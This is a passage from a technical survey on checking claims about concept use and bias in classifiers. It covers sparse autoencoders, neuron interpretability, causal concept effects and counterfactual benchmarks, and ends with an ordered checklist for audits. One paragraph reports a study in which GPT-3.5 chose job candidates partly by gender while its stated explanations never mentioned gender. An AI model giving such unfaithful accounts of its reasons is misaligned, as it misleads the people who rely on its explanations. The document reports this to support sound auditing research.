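*Qwen-Scope* (2026) selects units that are active substantially more often on toxic texts than on clean ones and uses them directly as a classifier, without naming them. Users can trace a positive result to particular units and tokens, which an ordinary classification head does not allow.

But this selection rule can bring back the bias that Dixon and colleagues found in 2017. In the Civil Comments data, comments about homosexual people are toxic unusually often, so a unit active on exactly those comments would be active about 4.5 times as often on toxic comments as on harmless ones. The rule could therefore select it as a toxicity unit, and the classifier would then flag harmless comments for mentioning the group. A person reading the unit's top texts might notice this, but only if those texts included harmless ones.

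### Splitting and absorption

Even a well-trained SAE may have no single unit for a concept that the network represents. In feature splitting, one human concept is spread over several specialised units. An SAE might have separate units for insults about intelligence, insults about appearance and insults in capital letters, but none for insults in general. A researcher who labels one of these units "insult" and tests only that unit will underestimate how much the classifier responds to insults.

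Feature absorption is harder to notice. A unit seems to represent a general concept but stays inactive in some cases where that concept is present, because a more specific unit activates instead. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the penalty on activations encourages this whenever one concept contains another.

Suppose hostility adds a vector h to the representation, and hostility towards Muslims adds a further vector s. The two vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The SAE could represent a comment hostile to Muslims, h + s, with one unit for each vector, for a total activation of 2. Or it could use a single unit in the direction of h + s, with an activation of √2 (about 1.41), and leave the general hostility unit at zero. Both solutions reconstruct the comment's representation perfectly, so the second, with its smaller total activation, has the lower loss.

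The unit named "hostility" would then respond to hostile comments about everyone except Muslims. An auditor who compared groups using this unit would conclude that the classifier doesn't respond to hostility towards Muslims, although it might respond strongly through the other unit. The auditor wouldn't see this gap in the top texts for "hostility", because they would all be hostile.

### How well do the units match?

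Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, measured how widely SAEs spread a concept. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to answer questions about invented people, with six kinds of question, such as birth city and employer, as the concepts. If B_k is unit k's share of the average activation for a concept, the effective number of units is

exp(−Σ B_k log B_k).

This measure is 1 if a single unit has all the activation, and 4 if four units share it equally. For an ordinary SAE, it was in the hundreds or thousands for each concept, and no unit had more than a tiny share of the activation.

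These numbers probably overstate the splitting, because the measure counts all activation on questions about birth cities, including activation from units that respond to people's names or to questions in general. A CAV computed without subtracting a baseline has the same problem.

To remedy this, Yang and colleagues used labels to train the SAE further, giving each concept its own unit and penalising correlations between these units and the rest. In the network's sixth layer, the right unit was the most active for every test question, and for 91% of questions with unfamiliar wording. Amplifying the unit for "university" made the model answer a question about a birth date with "Wesleyan University". Across all such swaps, the model correctly answered the substituted question 85% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the one-to-one match comes from their training and may not reflect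 how GPT-2 organises the information.

Looking at all the active units together doesn't solve the problem either. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) recorded which units were active on a noun, such as "shovel" in "This is a shovel", then added one to five adjectives. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the original units switched off, and more did so with each adjective. They should have stayed active, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

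Looking at one layer at a time may explain part of this. In the middle layers of the main model studied, about 60% of the lost units had been active earlier in the network, so the information may have been used and then dropped. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause, since SAEs designed to reduce it showed similar losses. If "peaceful" in front of "Muslims" has the same effect, a unit named "mentions Muslims" could be active on a bare mention and inactive on a friendly one. An auditor relying on that unit would miss many of the harmless comments that matter most.

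Bolik and colleagues also compared the units with human categories such as "bird". They counted two words as similar if both activated many of the same units. Groups formed this way matched human categories no better than groups formed from the network's ordinary vectors, and the overlap was almost unrelated to how typical a bird people consider a robin or a penguin to be.

The most direct comparison with human annotations uses images. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) allowed several units to stand for one annotated concept. They chose the best-matching unit, set aside the images it covered, and repeated the search on the remaining images until the F1 score stopped rising. They then tested the chosen units on pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a bird with a solid or a striped belly.

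Larger SAEs matched the annotations better but tended to respond less reliably when the attribute itself changed. More units mean more chances of finding one that happens to fit the labels, and even untrained SAEs scored higher when they were larger. Klotz and colleagues recommend using medium-sized SAEs and subtracting an untrained SAE's score from the trained one's.

### Finding concepts or measuring them

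Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and others argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are better at discovering unknown concepts than at handling known ones. When researchers specify the concept in advance, simpler methods tend to do better. In a comparison on 113 text classification tasks, classifiers using SAE units did no better than classifiers using the original representation. This is expected because SAE units are computed from that representation, so they can lose information but not add any. In another comparison with 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected concepts better than SAEs did.

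However, SAEs can list concepts nobody has thought of, which the simpler methods can't do. Peng and others give the example of finding which concepts predict how many people click on a headline. For fairness, they propose looking for unknown concepts that bias a model's output. They acknowledge that SAEs are also getting better at tasks involving known concepts.

This distinction explains much of the evidence on the biographies. SHIFT worked because people could look through 67 candidates and reject those unrelated to the job. It didn't require any unit to capture all of gender. Comparing how a toxicity classifier weighs hostility towards two groups differs because hostility is known in advance and the measurement has to be equally good for both groups. Splitting and absorption can make a unit fail for only one group. An SAE is therefore good for finding possible problems in such a classifier,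 which people can then test for with labelled examples.

### Are single neurons enough?

Researchers turned to SAEs because a network's own neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. A neuron here is a hidden unit in a layer's MLP, and it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to a token's representation. Several studies in 2026 suggest that neurons mix concepts less than they seemed to. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE units do.

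In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Its working hypothesis is that a network's neurons are mostly understandable and that the classic examples of mixed neurons came from outdated designs and weak tools. In an older image network, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, reports that neurons are sparse, can be described briefly and respond predictably.

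inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the claim about sparsity on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to keep their predictions almost unchanged, but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, an explanation that involves thousands of them isn't.

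In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate this neuron make it look like a mixture of computing and religion, but its effect on the output shows a single function, though that function is to produce a name. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

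These findings seem to conflict with Marks and colleagues, who found essentially none of the neurons in their biography classifier interpretable. But they used "neuron" for any single number in a representation, including numbers outside the MLP, and they studied a much smaller model. If recent design improvements are what made neurons more interpretable, the newer results may also not apply to *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, whose design dates from 2019.

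A neuron that responds to only one thing can also fail to match the concept it is named after, as the "John" neuron would if somebody called it "religion". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected, without using labelled examples, neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels.

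## How can a claim about a concept be checked against behaviour?

Researchers use probes, CAVs and sparse autoencoders to look for a concept inside the network. They can also test a classifier without examining its internals, by changing the concept in a text and comparing the outputs for the two versions. If a classifier uses negative sentiment, its output should change when the sentiment does.

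### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, gave this change a formal definition. If f is the classifier's output and a concept C changes from c to c′, the effect over a population of texts X is

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)],

where E is an average. The "do" means that somebody sets the concept to that value in every text, instead of picking out the texts that already have it. For a single text x, the effect is

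f(x′) − f(x),

where x′ is the counterfactual text, meaning what x would have been if the concept had been different and everything it doesn't influence had stayed the same.

For example, changing "terrible" to "wonderful" in "I saw these people. They are terrible." lowers the toxicity probability from 0.56 to 0.01, an effect of −0.55. If the same change lowered the probability for a complaint about computers from 0.05 to 0.01, its effect would be −0.04, and the average effect across the two texts would be about −0.30.

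Comparing the average scores of negative and positive texts doesn't isolate the effect of sentiment. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE* that if the negative texts in a collection also have more typos, the comparison mixes the effects of sentiment and typos.

Methods that look inside a network can produce a similar error. Goyal and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. The classifier learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar didn't change its prediction, so the causal effect of colour was zero, yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

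### Why changing a concept is more than swapping a word

Changing one word was enough in the example with "terrible", but often it isn't. In the comment "My boss cut my hours again and I can't pay my rent. He's a crook", replacing "crook" with "saint" produces sarcasm, and the comment is as hostile as before. To make it friendly, one would also have to rewrite the complaint.

Some concepts also influence others. A job applicant who had gone to university would probably list different jobs, so a counterfactual CV that adds only a degree may describe an unlikely person. Before writing a counterfactual, a researcher therefore has to decide which concepts influence which, and usually draws this as a causal graph, with an arrow from each concept to those it influences.

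Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, explain how the causal graph determines what to hold fixed when a concept is changed. A confounder influences both the changed concept and the text, so it must be held fixed. A mediator is a concept through which the changed concept influences the text. For example, education can influence work experience, which then influences the text. Letting mediators change gives the total effect of the concept, while holding them fixed gives its direct effect.

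The total and direct effects of a concept can lead to opposite conclusions about fairness. Where women have less access to education, gender has a total effect on a hiring classifier that considers only education, but no direct effect. Whether this is unfair depends on whether one objects to using gender or to passing on an existing disadvantage. A word-swap test measures something close to the direct effect.

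### Restaurant reviews edited by people

Researchers can use counterfactual texts to check other methods by comparing the effect a method predicts with the actual change in the classifier's output. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first large collection of natural texts for this purpose. Crowd workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing the opinion about the food, service, ambiance or noise and leaving the rest alone. This gave 15,089 texts, including the originals. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", and the overall rating drops from four stars to two.

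Five other workers rated every text. Changing the description of the food from bad to good raised their ratings by an average of 1.84 stars, and the same change for service raised them by 0.98. For a BERT classifier trained to predict the stars, the effects were 1.90 for food and 1.42 for service. Abraham and colleagues consider these values well aligned, but the classifier's response to service was about 45% larger than people's.

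They then tested six explanation methods, including TCAV and the removal method INLP, against a simple matching baseline. To predict how the classifier's output would change if a review called the food bad, the baseline finds another review that does so and has the same opinions about everything else, then compares the classifier's outputs for the two. Most of the methods did no better than the baseline. INLP tied with it at predicting the direction of an effect, and only one other method, a regression on the concept labels, matched the best result on any measure.

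The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the baseline had two inputs that TCAV lacked: which change to predict, and estimates of every concept in the review. Still, a researcher would have explained this classifier better by looking for similar reviews than by using TCAV.

A year later, Gat and colleagues found that using a language model to rewrite the reviews predicted the effects even better. Matching was up to a thousand times faster, and they recommended it where rewriting is too slow.

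### Texts from an artificial world

The edited reviews have a weakness as a standard, since nobody knows what a diner would really have written if the waiter had been friendly. In January 2026, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoided this problem by inventing the process that produces the texts. It works as follows:

1. Equations with random noise determine the value of each concept from the concepts that influence it.
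2. GPT-4o turns the values into a text, using an invented persona and a template based on the structure of a job interview, a forum post or a personal statement. It always picks the most likely next token, so the same instructions give the same text.
3. For the counterfactual, a program keeps the noise, persona and template, sets one concept to a new value, and recalculates every concept that depends on it.
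4. GPT-4o writes the text again from the new values.

There are three datasets, whose texts average between 311 and 351 words:

- In disease detection, a patient describes symptoms, and the classifier chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza. The disease influences all seven symptoms, and headache also depends on sensitivity to light and nasal congestion.
- In CV screening, the classifier rates an applicant from a personal statement. Gender, race and age influence education, which influences work experience, socioeconomic status, volunteering and certificates. The correct rating depends on education, experience, volunteering and certificates.
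- In workplace violence prediction, the classifier reads an interview with a nurse and predicts whether the nurse has experienced no violence, verbal violence or physical violence. Gender, race and age influence the nurse's licence and seniority, and gender and race influence the department. Years of service depend on age. All seven concepts influence the risk directly.

In the CV dataset, education is 0.4 × (race + age + gender) plus noise, rounded to a whole number from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). Men count as 1 and women as 0. For a Hispanic woman aged 33 to 44, race and age are both 1, so a noise value of 0.4 gives 1.2, which rounds to a bachelor's degree. If only her gender is changed, the same noise gives 1.6, which rounds to a master's. The higher degree can in turn add a certificate and raise the correct rating from "potential hire" to "recommended".

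The equation also gives white applicants more education than Black applicants, and Asian applicants the most. Toker and colleagues based the graph loosely on official statistics and don't claim that it describes real applicants. A benchmark for explanation methods only needs texts for which the effect of each change on the classifier is known, so the graph doesn't have to be realistic.

### How the explanation methods scored

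Toker and colleagues tested five classifiers. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small Qwen-2.5 model on 1,500 texts from each dataset, and gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions. They then used two measures to score how well each explanation method predicted the effects of concept changes.

Error distance combines three measures of how far the predicted effect is from the actual one, with 0 meaning a perfect prediction. Order-faithfulness, which builds on a criterion proposed by Gat and colleagues, is the share of comparisons in which the method correctly predicts which of two changes has the larger effect. If a change in education raises the probability of "recommended" by 0.30 and a change in gender raises it by 0.05, a method that predicts 0.60 and 0.10 gets the order right but both sizes wrong. Random predictions would score about 0.5 on order-faithfulness.

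The first two columns of scores are for single texts. The last column is for ranking concepts by overall importance, and its scores are averaged over the datasets.

| Method | Error distance | Order, single texts | Order, overall importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a network trained for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Matching on similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Matching on identical predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
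| Matching on general sentence vectors | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Matching with an untuned DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Counterfactuals written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Erasure with LEACE (disease texts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Concept attribution with ConceptSHAP | not tested | not tested | 0.41 |

ConceptSHAP applies the idea behind SHAP to concepts instead of words, and here it used TCAV's directions to represent them. Its ranking was worse than a random one would be on average. Erasure with LEACE did no better than guessing on single texts, but this may be because of how it was applied. Toker and colleagues describe computing the erasure from the network's last layer but applying it at the first, the embedding layer. If they did that, it changed vectors it was not designed for.

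The best method finds similar texts using a DeBERTa network trained to predict the same label as the classifiers. Part of its lead comes from the similarity between this network and the DeBERTa classifier it explains. The method's error was 0.16 for that classifier, compared with 0.34 for the next best method. For GPT-4o, its error was 0.48, compared with 0.52.

The poor result for written counterfactuals reverses the finding from the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues think that language models did well there because they edit texts much as people do, and people had written the reference texts. In the new benchmark, a good counterfactual has to follow the equations, which Gemini never saw. It had no way to know that a male applicant should have a master's degree. (The prompt also wasn't the best available. In a comparison on CVs, another prompt scored 0.58 for order against 0.54 for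 the one they used.)

A more capable language model couldn't guess invented equations either, so the result isn't a good reason to stop using written counterfactuals. Changing only an applicant's gender in the text gives a poor estimate of the total effect in this artificial world, but a reasonable estimate of the direct effect, which is often what a fairness claim is about.

### Little reaction to race and gender?

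Toker and colleagues also measured how sensitive each classifier is to each concept. For each text, they added up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the three labels, which gives a maximum of 2, and then averaged these sums over texts. They conclude that proprietary language models react much less to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to. The table gives some of the scores, with the effect of each concept on the correct label for comparison.

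| Concept | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence: race | 0.724 | 0.224 | 0.484 |
| Violence: gender | 0.594 | 0.227 | 1.271 |
| Violence: age | 0.300 | 0.226 | 1.154 |
| Violence: department | 1.203 | 0.227 | 1.232 |
| Violence: years of service | 0.256 | 0.211 | 0.613 |
| CVs: race | 0.417 | 0.374 | 0.636 |
| CVs: gender | 0.208 | 0.283 | 0.369 |
| CVs: age | 0.355 | 0.397 | 0.913 |
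| CVs: education | 0.679 | 0.437 | 1.357 |
| CVs: work experience | 0.727 | 0.381 | 0.866 |
| CVs: certificates | 0.227 | 0.329 | 0.599 |

The conclusion is stronger than these scores support. A nurse's race affected the output of GPT-4o, the only proprietary model, more than it affected the correct label. Of the eight concepts in the CVs, race had the third-largest effect on GPT-4o, ahead of volunteering and certificates. In the violence dataset, the effects of different concepts on Llama-3.1, whose weights are public, hardly differed, so its low scores for race and gender don't show that it was less sensitive to those two in particular. No experiment compared a model before and after the training that supposedly caused the effect. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

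The instructions matter too. Toker and colleagues told GPT-4o to use applicants' demographic information as well as their professional details, and told it that a nurse's race is linked to the risk of violence. A company screening CVs would hopefully not give a model these instructions.

Even a sensitivity near zero wouldn't establish fairness, because the scores are total effects. When the benchmark changes an applicant's gender from female to male, their education may rise too. If the better education raises the chance of a recommendation by 0.2 and a direct preference for women lowers it by 0.2, the total effect is zero even though the classifier discriminates against men. Conversely, a classifier that considers only education can still be sensitive to race.

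Absolute values hide the direction of an effect and can make random reactions look like sensitivity. A classifier that reacts slightly to wording will give a different output whenever GPT-4o rewrites the text, and these differences don't cancel out when only their absolute values are counted. This could account for most of Llama-3.1's score, which stayed between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts in the violence dataset. A classifier can also have the correct sensitivity and still be inaccurate. Qwen-2.5 scored 0.361 for gender in the CVs, almost exactly the correct value, but labelled only 49% of the CVs correctly.

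Procedural fairness, in the sense Nejadgholi and colleagues use, also requires checking whether education raises the rating equally for Black and white applicants, or whether hostility raises the toxicity score equally for comments about every group. The published scores average over all applicants, so they don't measure differences between groups. The comparison should use logits, because an offset between groups can look like unequal weighting in probabilities. A rise of 1 in the logit adds 0.03 to the probability if the logit starts at −4, but 0.23 if it starts at 0.

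### Whose version of the concept?

The benchmark's counterfactuals are exact by definition, but GPT-4o is part of the process that defines them, so whatever it writes when a concept changes counts as an effect of that concept.

One of the published pairs changes a marketing specialist's socioeconomic background from low to medium and leaves every other listed concept alone. The original statement describes succeeding "despite coming from a low socioeconomic background". The counterfactual adds that the applicant has "embraced opportunities to lead teams". A classifier that gives higher scores for leadership but doesn't use socioeconomic background would therefore appear to be sensitive to background.

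Thirteen annotators checked a sample of the texts. They found all the intended concept values in the disease texts and 97.9% in the interviews, but only 84.7% in the CVs. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters socially sensitive concepts, which would make the CVs least reliable for the concepts that a fairness study examines. GPT-4o was also one of the classifiers, so it classified texts that express each concept the way GPT-4o does.

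Researchers can limit such side effects when they generate texts. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, which uses the disease texts among others, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) accept a rewritten text only if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did. If a text fails, the model gets up to five more attempts. But the same model writes the texts and judges which concepts changed, so the check tests the model's version of a concept, which may differ from a person's. They chose this design because the model's version is what they want to describe.

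Reber and colleagues remove the side effects of rewriting by rewriting each text twice. They developed the method for reward models, which score chatbot answers, but it would also work for a toxicity classifier. Suppose that hostility raises a comment's logit by 1 and typos raise it by 0.3. When a language model rewrites a hostile comment with typos to make it friendly, it also corrects the typos, so the logit falls by 1.3. If the language model then makes the friendly version hostile again, the result still has no typos, and the logits of the two rewrites differ by 1, which is the correct effect of hostility.

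They prove that this gives the right average if the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the concept. It would not remove the problem in the marketing example. If GPT-4o gives leadership experience only to people from better-off backgrounds, the side effect depends on the direction, and the second rewrite does not cancel it.

### The same behaviour from different features

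A behavioural test measures the overall effect of a concept in the text on the output, which is the earlier product w × r. Because it measures the product directly, a difference in w can't be mistaken for a difference in treatment. For the same reason, the test can't show which latent feature is involved.

Two classifiers could give the same answers on every test text even if one has learned to recognise hostility and the other has learned a list of insulting adjectives. They would give different answers on a new hostile comment that contains none of those adjectives. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* relies on the fact that networks can behave alike while their internal representations differ. It trains a second network to behave like the original, but with representations in which researchers can change concepts.

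Asking a language model for its reasons doesn't reveal the feature behind its answer. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character but never gender. The swap shows that gender influenced the answer, but not how the network represents gender.

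The choice of concepts also limits what a behavioural test can show. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, a study of image classifiers, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) stress that a concept-based causal explanation holds only for the chosen concepts and the assumed relations between them. If the chosen concepts omit dialect, a behavioural test may attribute dialect's effect to hostility.

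### An order for the checks

Anyone who claims that a classifier treats a concept unequally can run the following checks. The order matters because failing an early check makes the later results hard to interpret. Only the last check, and the second if the detector is a probe or CAV, needs access to the network's internals.

1. Define the concept, and have members of each group label real comments about that group. This catches apparent unfairness that comes from outsiders' mistaken labels, and real unfairness that such labels hide.
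2. If a detector measures the concept, test it separately for each group on comments from a new source. Include friendly comments about the group and comments that are toxic without the concept. This catches a detector that tracks the topic or toxicity, and one that works for only one group.
3. Write counterfactual pairs about each group, and ask people which concepts differ within each pair. This catches side effects such as added achievements or a change in politeness.
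4. Rewrite some texts without changing the concept, and measure how much the output changes. This catches a "sensitivity" that is only a reaction to new wording.
5. Compare the effect of the concept across groups in logits, and compare the friendly versions with each other. The first comparison catches unequal weights and the second catches offsets. Using both "they" and "these people" as subjects shows how large a difference can arise without any group being named.
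6. Keep the concept and vary the context, as a challenge set does. This catches a classifier that relies too heavily on the concept for everyone, which equal effects would hide.
7. Compare error rates on real comments about and by each group. This catches problems that the written pairs don't contain, such as bias against a dialect.
8. If the claim names a latent feature, change that feature inside the network and repeat the fifth check. Then do the same with unrelated features, making changes of the same size. If the effect of the concept shrinks no more than it does with the unrelated features, the claim names the wrong feature, or other features can take its place.
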